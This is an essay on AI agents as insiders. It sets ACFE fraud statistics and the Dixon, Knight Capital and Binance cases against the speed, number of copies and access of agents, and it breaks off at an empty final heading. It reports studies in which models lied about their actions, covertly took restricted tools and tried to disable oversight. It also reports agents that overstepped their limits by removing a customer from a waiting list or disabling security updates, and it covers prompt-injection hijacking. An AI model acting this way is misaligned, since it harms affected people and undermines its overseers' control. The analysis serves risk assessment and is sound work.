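# Where Human Insider-Fraud Patterns Fail to Carry Over to AI Agents

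## What fraud statistics measure and what an AI agent is trusted with

Occupational fraud is using one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. A purchasing manager commits it by taking kickbacks from a supplier, and a bookkeeper by writing company cheques to herself. Both already have the access they need, because their employer gave them the supplier list or the chequebook to do their work.

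Organisations now give similar access to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, accounts and permissions to pursue a task over many steps. Much of what we know about the cost of misplaced trust comes from studies of human fraud. Some of those findings depend on facts about people, such as how fast a person can steal without colleagues noticing, so we have no reason to assume those findings hold for software.

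### The survey and its main patterns

The most widely used figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators that published its first study in 1996. For the fourteenth edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the ACFE asked certified examiners between July and September 2025 to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, from 143 countries and territories. A case qualified only if a person had defrauded the organisation they worked for, the investigation was complete, and the examiner was reasonably sure who had done it. The sample is biased towards large frauds because each examiner reported only their largest case, and it excludes frauds that went undetected.

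The median loss was $104,000. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, and a quarter cost $600,000 or more. The mean was $1,457,000, fourteen times the median, because a minority of very large frauds pull it up. The ACFE uses the median as its measure of a typical fraud and for most of its comparisons between groups. That is sensible for describing ordinary cases, but the median reveals little about the worst ones.

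Authority makes a large difference to the typical loss:

| Perpetrator's position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

Losses vary widely within each row. A quarter of employee frauds cost at least $305,000, while a quarter of executive frauds cost $96,000 or less, so many junior employees caused larger losses than many executives.

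A fraud's duration matters at least as much as the fraudster's rank. The third of frauds in the sample that came to light within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while the 5% that ran longer than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000. Executives' frauds also last longer, so the medians alone can't separate the effect of rank from that of duration.

### An accounting of loss

A short formula helps to pull these things apart. Let A be the value within an actor's reach, where reach means everything an insider or agent can spend, move, change or delete with the access it holds or can obtain. Let n be the number of people acting, or the number of running copies of an AI model. Let v be the loss rate of each, which is the money lost per unit of time while the scheme runs (the ACFE calls this velocity). And let T be the time to stop, counted from the first harmful act until someone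 detects and halts it. Then:

loss = the smaller of A and n × v × T

The actors would take n × v × T if the supply were unlimited, but it runs out once they have taken A.

For the median executive, treated as acting alone, v is $20,700 a month and T is 23 months, so the product is about $475,000. This necessarily matches the survey's median loss, because the ACFE calculates the loss rate for each position by dividing the median loss by the median duration. The calculation does not show that an executive steals $20,700 every month. Someone who took $5,000 a month for a year and a half and then $77,000 a month for five months would have the same total and the same average rate. The executive with the median loss also need not be the one with the median duration.

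The survey's duration bands allow a rough check on whether loss grows with time. The last column below shows each band's median loss divided by its midpoint.

| Time before detection | Median loss | Implied loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | $40,000 | $13,300 |
| 7–12 months | $100,000 | $11,100 |
| 13–18 months | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | $250,000 | $8,300 |
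| 37–48 months | $429,000 | $10,200 |
| 49–60 months | $800,000 | $14,800 |

From the first band to the last, the midpoint grows eighteenfold and the median loss twentyfold, so loss is roughly proportional to duration across frauds. This doesn't show that losses from any single fraud grow at a steady pace, because each row covers different perpetrators, and those who lasted five years may have been more senior, or better at hiding, from the beginning. For human fraud, v is best read as an average over the life of a scheme.

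With that caution, we can use the formula to see how authority affects losses. The median executive fraud costs 9.5 times as much as the median employee fraud. The executive's loss rate is 3.3 times as high and the fraud lasts 2.9 times as long, which together account for the difference. On these averages, seniority raises the speed of loss and the time before discovery by similar factors.

An accomplice can raise v or A as well as n. In the survey, the median loss was $55,000 for people who acted alone, $125,000 for pairs and $324,000 for groups of three or more, and the median duration was 12 months for all of them. That is about $4,600 a month for a lone fraudster, about $5,200 for each member of a pair and as much as $9,000 for each member of a trio. The ACFE suggests that losses are larger partly because people working together can get around controls more easily. Many controls rely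 on separation of duties, which splits a sensitive action between parties so that none can complete it alone. If the clerk who enters invoices and the manager who approves them collude, the split gives no protection.

The survey's loss tables contain no figure for A because they record only what perpetrators took, not what they could have taken. In a theft that goes unnoticed for two years, A is probably not what limits the loss. An executive stealing $20,700 a month from a $5 million account under their authority would need twenty years to empty it, and would be discovered or retire first. If an agent with the same authority could send one $10,000 payment every second (the figures are invented), it would empty the account in 500 seconds, and ten copies working together would need 50.

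In general, the time to exhaust the reach is A ÷ (n × v). If T is longer than this, the loss equals A, and modest improvements in detection don't reduce it. Cutting the response time from two hours to one, for example, would save none of that $5 million. If T is shorter, any faster response reduces the loss. The harm ceiling is the largest loss an actor could cause with a given reach before being stopped, calculated at the highest rate the access permits. Actual losses can fall well below it, since an actor able to empty an account may not do so.

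The formula fits some harms badly. A deleted database has no set price, so its value in A has to be something like the cost of rebuilding it plus the business lost in the meantime. Financial statement fraud, in which someone falsifies the accounts, is also hard to fit. The ACFE recorded the size of the misstatement in these cases because the losses fall on many stakeholders and are hard to total, but a misstatement can exceed any sum the perpetrator had the power to spend. Such cases make up 6% of the sample but 20% of cases from executive and upper-management departments, so some of the money in the executive figures was misreported rather than stolen.

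### How an agent gets its access

A typical agent is built around a large language model, a system trained on text that produces its output a piece at a time. Other software connects the model to tools. For example, the model might produce a request to look up an unpaid invoice. The software runs the query and returns the result, and the model then produces the next request, perhaps to schedule a payment. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something interrupts it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to make decisions and take action with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals.

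An agent's credentials identify it to other systems, and its permissions determine what it can do there. The credential is often a key or token, a string of characters sent with each request. A well-designed token expires quickly and covers one narrow function, such as reading invoices from a single supplier. An organisation can also delegate part of a named employee's rights to the agent, which then acts on that employee's behalf.

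The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege, which gives each party only the access its work requires. This is easier to apply to a payroll clerk, whose duties an employer can list in advance, than to an agent that chooses its own steps toward a goal. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

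In practice, people follow the principle loosely. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on replies to the concept paper, describes people who share their passwords with agents and developers who give agents long-lived keys that anyone who finds them can use. Other agents run inside a user's local account, where they can reach everything the account can and act as that user. Most of these shortcuts increase A in the formula without anyone having decided that the agent needs more. They also make it harder to tell from the records who did what, which may lengthen T. Requiring a human to approve each step may not solve these problems, since NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading.

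The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. The company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like the trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out this deployment.

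### Copies

A copy is one running instance of a model. A company that runs one agent and wants ten can start nine more copies, whereas nine more accountants would each have a different history and temperament. All the copies use the same trained weights, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2024), said that every part of the service for its model Claude loads the same unchanging file. Copies can also direct one another. Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave describes one instance acting as an orchestrator that sends instructions to subagents, which are also instances of Claude.

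Agents that share the same weights don't always act the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may respond differently to prompts that look the same, because the model's output is partly random and the agents' surroundings differ. Still, a flaw in the weights is present in every copy, and the same kind of situation may trigger it in many of them. This is called correlated failure, in which several people or copies go wrong in the same way at once because they share a cause. Human colleagues can also fail together, for instance under a dishonest boss, but accomplices usually have to find and trust one another first, while copies can fail together without any agreement.

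How n enters the formula depends on where the copies work. If ten copies have access to the same account, they share a single A and only drain it sooner, but if they work at ten different companies, each has its own A and the combined loss can be ten times as large.

### Agents as insiders

In security work, an insider is someone with legitimate access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations with high-stakes deployments should treat AI models as insiders. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and a harmful action, and point out that official US definitions don't require malice, so they cover careless employees as well as spies. By this account, models qualify because they now have authorised access to sensitive networks and can take harmful actions. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel"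 and may not cover AI models.

One can accept this and still think that Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. The two elements establish that an agent can do an insider's kind of harm, but not how fast the harm proceeds, how many actors take part or who would notice, all of which a fraud examiner would want to know. The Australian Signals Directorate instead regards AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and wants organisations to manage them within their existing cyber security frameworks, although it too warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat. For estimating losses, what we call an agent matters less than what it can access. Anthropic compares a business that deploys Claude to an owner who takes on staff from an agency whose rules of conduct take precedence over the owner's, which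 captures the working relationship fairly well.

An AI agent can be an insider, but what it does on its own does not count as occupational fraud. It has no salary or personal wealth to increase, and the ACFE's survey includes only frauds committed by a person. If an agent emptied its employer's accounts, the loss would not qualify for the survey unless a human had used the agent to steal.

### Four kinds of cause

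Losses through agents have several causes, and only one of them resembles fraud.

The first is deliberate wrongdoing, where the harmful act or its concealment is part of the model's aim. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models lied about their actions, covertly gained access to restricted tools or tried to disable oversight. They add that behaviour seen in tests built to provoke it may not carry over to ordinary use.

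Reckless pursuit of a task is different because the agent is working towards its user's goal but overrides limits or other people's interests on the way. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicised a small example from a news report. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted the booking but had not explicitly approved the method, and the agent could not undo the removal. The directorate's guidance describes a more serious case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts.

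A model can also cause large losses through simple error, even when nothing is wrong with its aims. It may invent a figure, misread an ambiguous instruction or confuse a live database with a test one.

The remaining cause is hijacking by outsiders. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them using its own legitimate permissions. An attacker with stolen keys can do much the same without involving the model. Human insiders can exploit agents too. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases, a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent, which has permission to delete the logs, does so. If the employee did this to cover a theft, the case would be ordinary occupational fraud with the agent used as a tool.

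Misalignment usually means that an AI model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Deliberate wrongdoing and reckless pursuit of a task both count. Pistillo and colleagues treat mistakes as a separate category, a distinction worth keeping because better factual accuracy would prevent many errors but would not stop a model from knowingly working around its limits. In hijacking, the aims come from someone else, though a model that resisted injected instructions more reliably would be hijacked less often. Real incidents can be hard to classify. A deletion that looks reckless may have begun with a misread instruction, and telling the two apart requires a record of the information the agent had when it acted.

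The cause of a loss also affects its rate and duration. Fraudsters generally want to keep their jobs and go on stealing, and they hide what they do. Only 11% of the ACFE's cases involved no concealment. They have good reason to hold v down so that T stays long, and the monthly rates in the survey probably reflect this restraint as much as the limits of human speed. A confused agent has no such reason to go slowly, and a hijacker who expects discovery within the hour has good reason to hurry.

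### Which terms change

The comparison depends on which of A, n, v and T change when the trusted party is an AI agent, and in which direction. It seems clear that n and v increase, since extra copies are easy to start and NIST observes that the speed and scale of agents' operations can far surpass those of humans. A could increase or decrease. An agent may receive on its first day access that an employee would take years to gain, but an organisation can also limit it to a token that permits less than a clerk's login.

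T is the hardest to predict. Software can record every action and halt another program in an instant. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, and tips from colleagues and others, which expose more human frauds than any other method, depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. T would have to fall steeply to offset the rise in v. At the hypothetical rate of $10,000 a second, an agent would pass the median executive's 23-month total in 48 seconds.

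## The comptroller of Dixon, Illinois: a human fraud from start to discovery

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller in charge of the money of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 residents, stole $53,740,394 from it between December 1990 and April 2012. The court records are detailed enough to explain why the thefts began slowly and why nobody stopped them for 21 years. Much of the explanation is in Crundwell's career, daily routine and private life, none of which has an obvious counterpart in an AI agent.

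### Trust built over two decades

Crundwell started work in Dixon's finance department in 1970, while still at high school, and became comptroller and treasurer in 1983, according to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office). She handled all of the city's finances from then until her arrest, the U.S. Department of Justice said when it announced her guilty plea. She moved money between the city's accounts, signed its cheques, collected its post and advised the council on its budget. If Dixon had separated these duties, a second person would have seen either the payments or the bank statements.

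People at city hall relied on what Crundwell knew. The mayor, James Burke, told the Associated Press (2012) that she had an encyclopedic knowledge of city business, down to which drawer held a particular document. In 2011, when she had been stealing for two decades, a city commissioner praised her because "she looks after every tax dollar as if it were her own". A federal appeals court quoted the remark when it upheld her sentence (*United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell*, FindLaw).

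The first known theft was small. Prosecutors said that Crundwell took at least $25,000 from the city's Sister Cities account between August 1988 and May 1990, according to Shaw Local's *2013 events in the Rita Crundwell scandal* (2013), a local news timeline. When the theft began, she had worked for Dixon for 18 years, five of them as comptroller. Investigators may have missed earlier thefts. Crundwell's own dates were unreliable, as she at first told investigators that the stealing began in 1999 or 2000 and came to about $10 million.

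### The secret account and the false invoices

On 18 December 1990, Crundwell opened a bank account in the names of the City of Dixon and "RSCDA". The letters supposedly stood for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account, but the city had no such account, and she told nobody there about the one she had opened.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* describes how the money moved. Dixon's share of state taxes arrived in a money market account at one bank. Crundwell had that bank wire money to the Capital Development Fund, a genuine city account at another bank, and she also paid in cheques from other city accounts. She then wrote cheques on the fund payable to "Treasurer", signed them as treasurer and deposited them in the secret account. Until that deposit, the money moved only between accounts the city really used. The secret account's cheques named the holder as "R.S.C.D.A.,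 c/o Rita Crundwell" and left out the city's name.

She also needed paperwork to explain the withdrawals to the city's auditors, so she made up invoices from the State of Illinois. Federal prosecutors counted 159 of them. In a later lawsuit, the city put the number at 179 and complained that the invoices lacked the state agency's logo and a contact name, Shaw Local (2013) reported.

Crundwell completed the whole sequence on 8 September 2009. She moved $350,000 from two city accounts into the Capital Development Fund, wrote a cheque for the same amount to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. A false invoice described the payment as the cost of a sewer project. She then sent $225,000 on to her horse business to cover a cheque already written for a quarter horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

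This took no technical skill, but it took steady work. In September 2011 alone, there were 84 cheques and 40 other withdrawals from the secret account, according to Garry's *Criminal Complaint* (2012), the FBI affidavit that preceded the arrest.

### How the thefts grew

The city lost an average of about $210,000 a month over 256 months, ten times the loss rate of the median executive in the ACFE's survey. The scheme also lasted eleven times as long, so the total was 113 times the survey's executive median. Monthly losses rose steeply over the course of the scheme.

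| Period | Average loss per month | Multiple of the survey's executive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $15,100 | 0.7 |
| December 1990 to June 2006 | $127,000 | 6 |
| July 2006 to March 2012 | $436,000 | 21 |
| 2008 (peak year) | $483,000 | 23 |
| Whole scheme | $210,000 | 10 |

The rates for 1991 and 2008 come from the U.S. attorney's yearly totals of $181,000 and $5.8 million. I split the final total at July 2006 by subtracting the amounts that Garry traced through the bank records. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the early thefts were larger in today's money than they look.

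From 1991 to 2008 the yearly theft grew 32-fold, or about 23% a year. Whatever Crundwell's reasons, starting small gave the city time to get used to being short of money. Dixon cut its street department from nine people to six and resurfaced only 65 blocks in a decade. Crundwell told officials that the economy was weak and the state was paying late. A gap of $5.8 million in the first year would have been much harder to explain away.

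According to the appeals court's account on FindLaw, the thefts averaged 28% of the city's budget in the last six years. At roughly $5.3 million a year, that implies a budget of about $19 million, so Dixon probably never had $53.7 million in its accounts at one time. Crundwell could take that much because new taxes kept refilling the accounts. For a long fraud, A therefore has to include money that arrives during the scheme. A thief who emptied the accounts all at once would have taken far less, and the city would have noticed as soon as it failed to make payroll.

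### A colleague finds the account

Statements for the secret account came to the city's post office box, and Crundwell collected the mail. When she was on vacation, a relative or another employee picked it up and set her mail aside.

In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of four weeks' paid holiday, and the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, stood in for her. Swanson usually asked the bank only for statements for the accounts that Crundwell named, according to *Dixon Fraud*, a University of New Mexico teaching case. That October she was in a hurry and asked for statements for all the accounts. One was for an account she had never heard of, and it showed spending on horses and jewellery. Burke told Shaw Local (2012) that Swanson said she had looked at everything and could not connect it with any city business. He told her to keep quiet and went to the FBI.

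The appeals court wrote that the statement reached the mayor by accident. Swanson's request was broad enough to include it by chance, but the opportunity to make the request came from Crundwell's absence. Employers can create the same opportunity on purpose by requiring people in sensitive posts to take an unbroken period off while someone else does their job. This rule, called mandatory leave, works against frauds that need constant attention from one person.

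Crundwell's absence alone did not expose the fraud. Swanson had prepared the treasurer's report several times before without coming across the account, and she found it in 2011 because she got her information straight from the bank instead of relying on Crundwell's list. To expose a fraud like this, mandatory leave needs a stand-in who does the whole job from independent records, and it has to last long enough for a statement or an awkward query to arrive. It is much less effective if an accomplice stays behind to keep up the concealment.

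After the fraud was discovered, the FBI watched Crundwell steal for months, as The Washington Times (2013) reported, before arresting her on 17 April 2012. From the start of October to the end of March, at least $2.77 million more went into the secret account. That was about 5% of the final total, which may have been an acceptable loss for a secure case.

### Wealth in plain sight

Crundwell's salary was $80,000 in 2011. She kept more than 400 quarter horses and bought a motor home for $2,108,000, about 26 times that salary. Shaw Local (2012) found in public local property records that she built stables in 1997 and an extension in 2000 that more than doubled the size of her house. Burke told the FBI that she lived luxuriously, but only after Swanson had shown him the bank statement. The court documents mention no earlier report about her wealth.

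Crundwell was a successful horse breeder, and she told people that she sold show horses for $400,000 or more, Burke said to CPA Practice Advisor (2013). Her co-workers thought her money came from the horses, but the city was paying for them.

A behavioural red flag such as living beyond one's means is weaker protection than its frequency among fraudsters suggests. Surveys count how many known fraudsters showed the sign, while a colleague has to judge whether someone who shows it is a fraudster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 employees are stealing. Of those, 40 live visibly beyond their pay, but so do 5% of the honest employees, thanks to an inheritance, a spouse's income or debt. Then 535 people show the sign and only 40 of them, or 7%, are thieves, so a colleague who sees it and says nothing will usually be right. We can't tell from one case how often people do speak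 up, but in Dixon the sign was about as plain as it could be, and it still didn't lead to the discovery.

### What the auditors and the bank missed

CliftonLarsonAllen, a large accounting firm, audited Dixon until 2005, when a local accountant, Samuel Card, took over. The firm also did the city's monthly bookkeeping and payroll, so it was partly auditing its own work.

In 2010 the bank sent one of the firm's accountants a reply identifying the secret account, which was missing from the list of city accounts. She testified that nobody followed up, and that doing so in an audit would probably have exposed the theft. The firm maintained that by then it was only compiling the city's financial statements, which involves little or no checking. The city alleged that when the auditors did ask about the account, Crundwell told them it was the "Reagan Statue Committee Fund", a plausible name in Ronald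 Reagan's boyhood home. Shaw Local (2013) reported Card's testimony that he had simply signed off on the audit. Partners at CliftonLarsonAllen also handled Crundwell's personal tax returns, one of which showed that she spent $304,329 more than she earned.

The bank had opened an account in the city's name for one official acting alone. The city's lawyer, Devon Bruce, told the radio reporter Jim Anderson that the bank should have asked for a council resolution and a second signatory. Claims Journal (2013) reported that a former branch manager conceded in a deposition that the bank had not followed reasonable commercial standards. The bank replied that the city had also been negligent, and the auditors blamed the city for giving Crundwell total control.

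All of them had relied on information Crundwell supplied. Bruce suggested that the auditors could have phoned the supposed vendors or asked to see the sewer mains. Like Swanson's request to the bank, either check would have used evidence she did not control.

The defendants settled out of court in September 2013 for $40 million, of which CliftonLarsonAllen paid $35.15 million, the bank $3.85 million and Card's firm $1 million, according to Shaw Local's *City settles out of court with bank, auditors* (2013). Legal fees took about $10.3 million of that. The sale of Crundwell's horses, houses and other property raised roughly another $10 million. The city therefore recovered about $39.7 million, or 74% of what it had lost, without counting interest, and only a quarter of the recovered money came from Crundwell's assets. Two years after the settlement, the state regulator reprimanded a former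 audit partner and fined them $5,000, according to Kraft and Allen's *Dixon, IL Record Breaking Embezzlement still making waves* (2015).

### Slow thefts in the CERT study

Dixon is an extreme case, so a larger group is a useful comparison. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), from the CERT cyber security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, mostly in US banking and finance. It drew on Secret Service files on crimes committed since 2005. Nearly all of the insiders had been convicted, so the sample leaves out frauds that employers handled quietly. It also leaves out simple thefts from cash drawers.

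The researchers could date the main events for 47 of the insiders. On average, the first known theft came more than five years after hiring and went undetected for another 32 months. Crundwell waited 18 years, and her secret account went undiscovered for nearly 21 more. She was an outlier in both respects, but her case followed the same order, with a long period of apparently honest work and then a long theft.

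Cummings and colleagues conclude that criminals who went "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The evidence that they did more damage is thin. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months cost $479,000 on average, only 25% more than the $382,750 average for shorter ones, and the researchers say the data show no definitive correlation. Neither average can include the sample's largest loss, $28 million, which alone would add $700,000 to the average even in a group of 40. In the ACFE's much larger sample, however, losses rose roughly in proportion to duration. The CERT figures better support a narrower claim, that monthly losses tend to be lower in long frauds. Accountants, for example, took about $11,600 a month for an average of 41 months, while customer service staff took $18,400 a month for ten.

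Cummings and colleagues also offer a hypothesis for later research about how long service can weaken controls. As managers gain trust, their organisation may relax its checks on them. It then learns less about any fraud, so the trust seems justified. This loop fits Dixon closely. Their diagrams of how fraud develops also include mandatory vacations and anonymous reporting. Among cases with a known method of detection, audits exposed 41% and fraud-monitoring software only 6%.

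### The human dependencies

The Dixon fraud depended on several facts about its perpetrator that may not hold for an AI agent, and the later cases test them.

- Crundwell worked for the city for 13 years before she controlled its accounts. An agent can receive comparable access on its first day.
- She began with small sums, and the thefts took 17 years to reach their peak. A hijacked or malfunctioning agent may do its greatest damage at once, before there are any small losses to notice.
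- She moved money by phoning a bank and writing cheques, 19 of them to "Treasurer" in the last seven months. Software can make thousands of payments in that time.
- She had to be there to collect the post, write the invoices and answer questions. An agent needs no holiday, and another copy can take over its work.
- She spent the money where neighbours and colleagues could see it. An agent has no use for a motor home, so even this weak signal disappears.
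- She had property to seize and a career and liberty to lose. After a loss caused by an agent, the victim can recover money only from whoever received it or from the people and companies responsible.

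## Knight Capital and Binance: losses that take minutes

Rita Crundwell took $53.7 million from Dixon over 21 years. The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than eight times as much in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. On 29 October 2026, thieves moved about $6.3 billion out of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it within about 20 minutes.

Knight's loss came from faulty trading software, and Binance's came from outside attackers who used one of the company's internal AI tools during the attack. Neither case involved an AI agent acting on its own, but both are useful tests of whether speed increases losses, because the harm happened at computer speed and the response mostly at human speed.

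### How Knight's orders multiplied

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The program at fault was a router, which split each customer's order for shares (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

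Seven years later, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, to switch the new code on. It began installing the code on its eight servers on 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to.

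On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders after the customers' orders were complete. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so it was probably buying at prices it had pushed up. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

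Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them on arrival. Nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30. The faulty trading then lasted about half that long.

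Senior staff saw a large position building up almost as soon as trading began. But their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The shares were also collecting in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still had Power Peg, and further orders triggered it there. The attempted fix raised n in the loss formula, because more copies of the faulty program were now running.

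### The speed calculation

The median executive in the ACFE's survey takes about 47 cents a minute, averaged over the roughly 43,800 minutes in a month. Knight Capital lost about $10.2 million a minute.

| | Median executive fraud | Knight Capital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rate | $0.47 a minute | $10.2 million a minute | 22 million times higher |
| Time to stop | 23 months | 45 minutes | 22,000 times shorter |
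| Loss | $475,000 | $460 million | 970 times larger |

The last line follows from the two above it, apart from rounding. Knight lost money 22 million times as fast as the executive, but its staff stopped the loss only 22,000 times sooner, so the total loss was 970 times as large. To hold the loss to the executive median, they would have had to stop the router within 2.8 seconds.

In general, an agent's speed increases the loss only when detection and response don't speed up as much. If an agent works a thousand times faster than a person and its operator stops it a thousand times sooner, the loss is the same. Either detection or response can take up most of the time before the activity is stopped. In Dixon, nearly all of that time passed before anyone noticed the theft. At Knight, people noticed within moments but needed most of an hour to halt the trading.

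The figure of 970 needs care because Knight's loss rate is an average, and part of the loss may have come after the orders stopped, when the firm got rid of the shares. More importantly, Knight is an extreme case chosen after the fact. People still discuss it because it lost so much, while a software error caught in ten seconds never becomes the subject of an SEC order. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices.

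Dixon is a fairer comparison for Knight because it is also an extreme case. Knight lost money about 2.1 million times faster than Crundwell stole it on average, but was stopped about 250,000 times sooner, so the loss was 8.6 times as large. The rest of the factor of 970 comes from comparing a record failure with a typical fraud. Even the factor of 8.6 can't be attributed to speed alone, since a broker with a tenth of US share trading could commit far more money than a city of 16,000 people ever had.

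### Automatic halts

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. Its market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Knight was the first firm to face a case under the rule. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, about 2.6% of what the error had cost the firm.

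Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how it responded to incidents, and whether its capital limits automatically blocked orders before they reached the market. The law firm WilmerHale's summary of the case, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, recommends that brokers consider, among other measures, controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

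A halt of this kind could have prevented most of Knight's loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it had not connected that limit to the router. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. At the average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. If Knight had blocked further orders at that point, and its loss had stayed proportional to its position, it would have lost about $140,000.

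Such a limit speeds up detection and also fixes how much money the software can commit before a person has to approve more. This lowers A, the value within reach, and means the software's speed no longer matters much. Knight's monitoring screen could not cap the amount committed because it depended on someone watching it, remembering the limits and deciding to act.

Knight already used automatic shutdowns in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies stopped when they exceeded their limits. But a false alarm stops legitimate business, and a large broker that disconnects itself by mistake leaves many customers unable to trade. That may be why firms prefer to leave the decision to halt to people, though a person who first has to work out whether the alarm is real will often take minutes.

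### Binance: months of preparation, minutes of theft

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Like other exchanges, it keeps some of its customers' money in hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can make withdrawals, and the rest offline in cold storage. An internal system checks each withdrawal and then signs it, which authorises the payment. The attackers got access to this system, so they did not need to steal the keys to the wallets.

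The attackers took months to prepare the theft. According to Binance's initial report, which The Block (2026) summarised, they infected an engineer's computer in June through a tampered download. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and changed the passwords and other credentials, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they infected another employee's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of these machines had permission to install software on Binance's systems, and nine days later the attackers used that permission to begin the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea rejected the claim (Khaleej Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack*, 2026).

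Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) reconstructs the theft itself from the data of two firms that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs and Elliptic. The largest transfers with known times were these:

| Time on 29 October (UTC) | Assets taken | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:05–20:09 | XRP | $296 million | $0.3 billion |
| Shortly after 20:10 | Solana | $96 million | $0.4 billion |
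| 20:20 | Bitcoin | $1.47 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 20:20–20:22 | Assets on the Tron network | $628 million | $2.5 billion |
| 20:24 | Ether and other assets on the Ethereum network, in a single transaction | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion |

The attackers took about $5 billion in 19 minutes, or $263 million a minute, 26 times Knight's rate. An internal alert reached Binance's staff at about the time the bitcoin left, according to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*. The largest transfer went through four minutes later.

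Binance responded quickly by human standards. Mint's *Binance Hack* recounted that executives gathered an emergency team of around 100 people, first on a messaging platform and then on a conference call. The company suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had also given themselves a standing permission over one of the Ethereum wallets that worked independently of Binance's withdrawal system.

Binance did not manage to revoke the permission until 00:10, four hours and five minutes after the first theft. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), one reason for the delay was that Binance splits control of its wallet keys between several parties, so nobody could cancel the permission with a single key. This form of separation of duties normally protects against insider theft, but here it failed to prevent the theft and slowed the response.

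### Why reach set the limit

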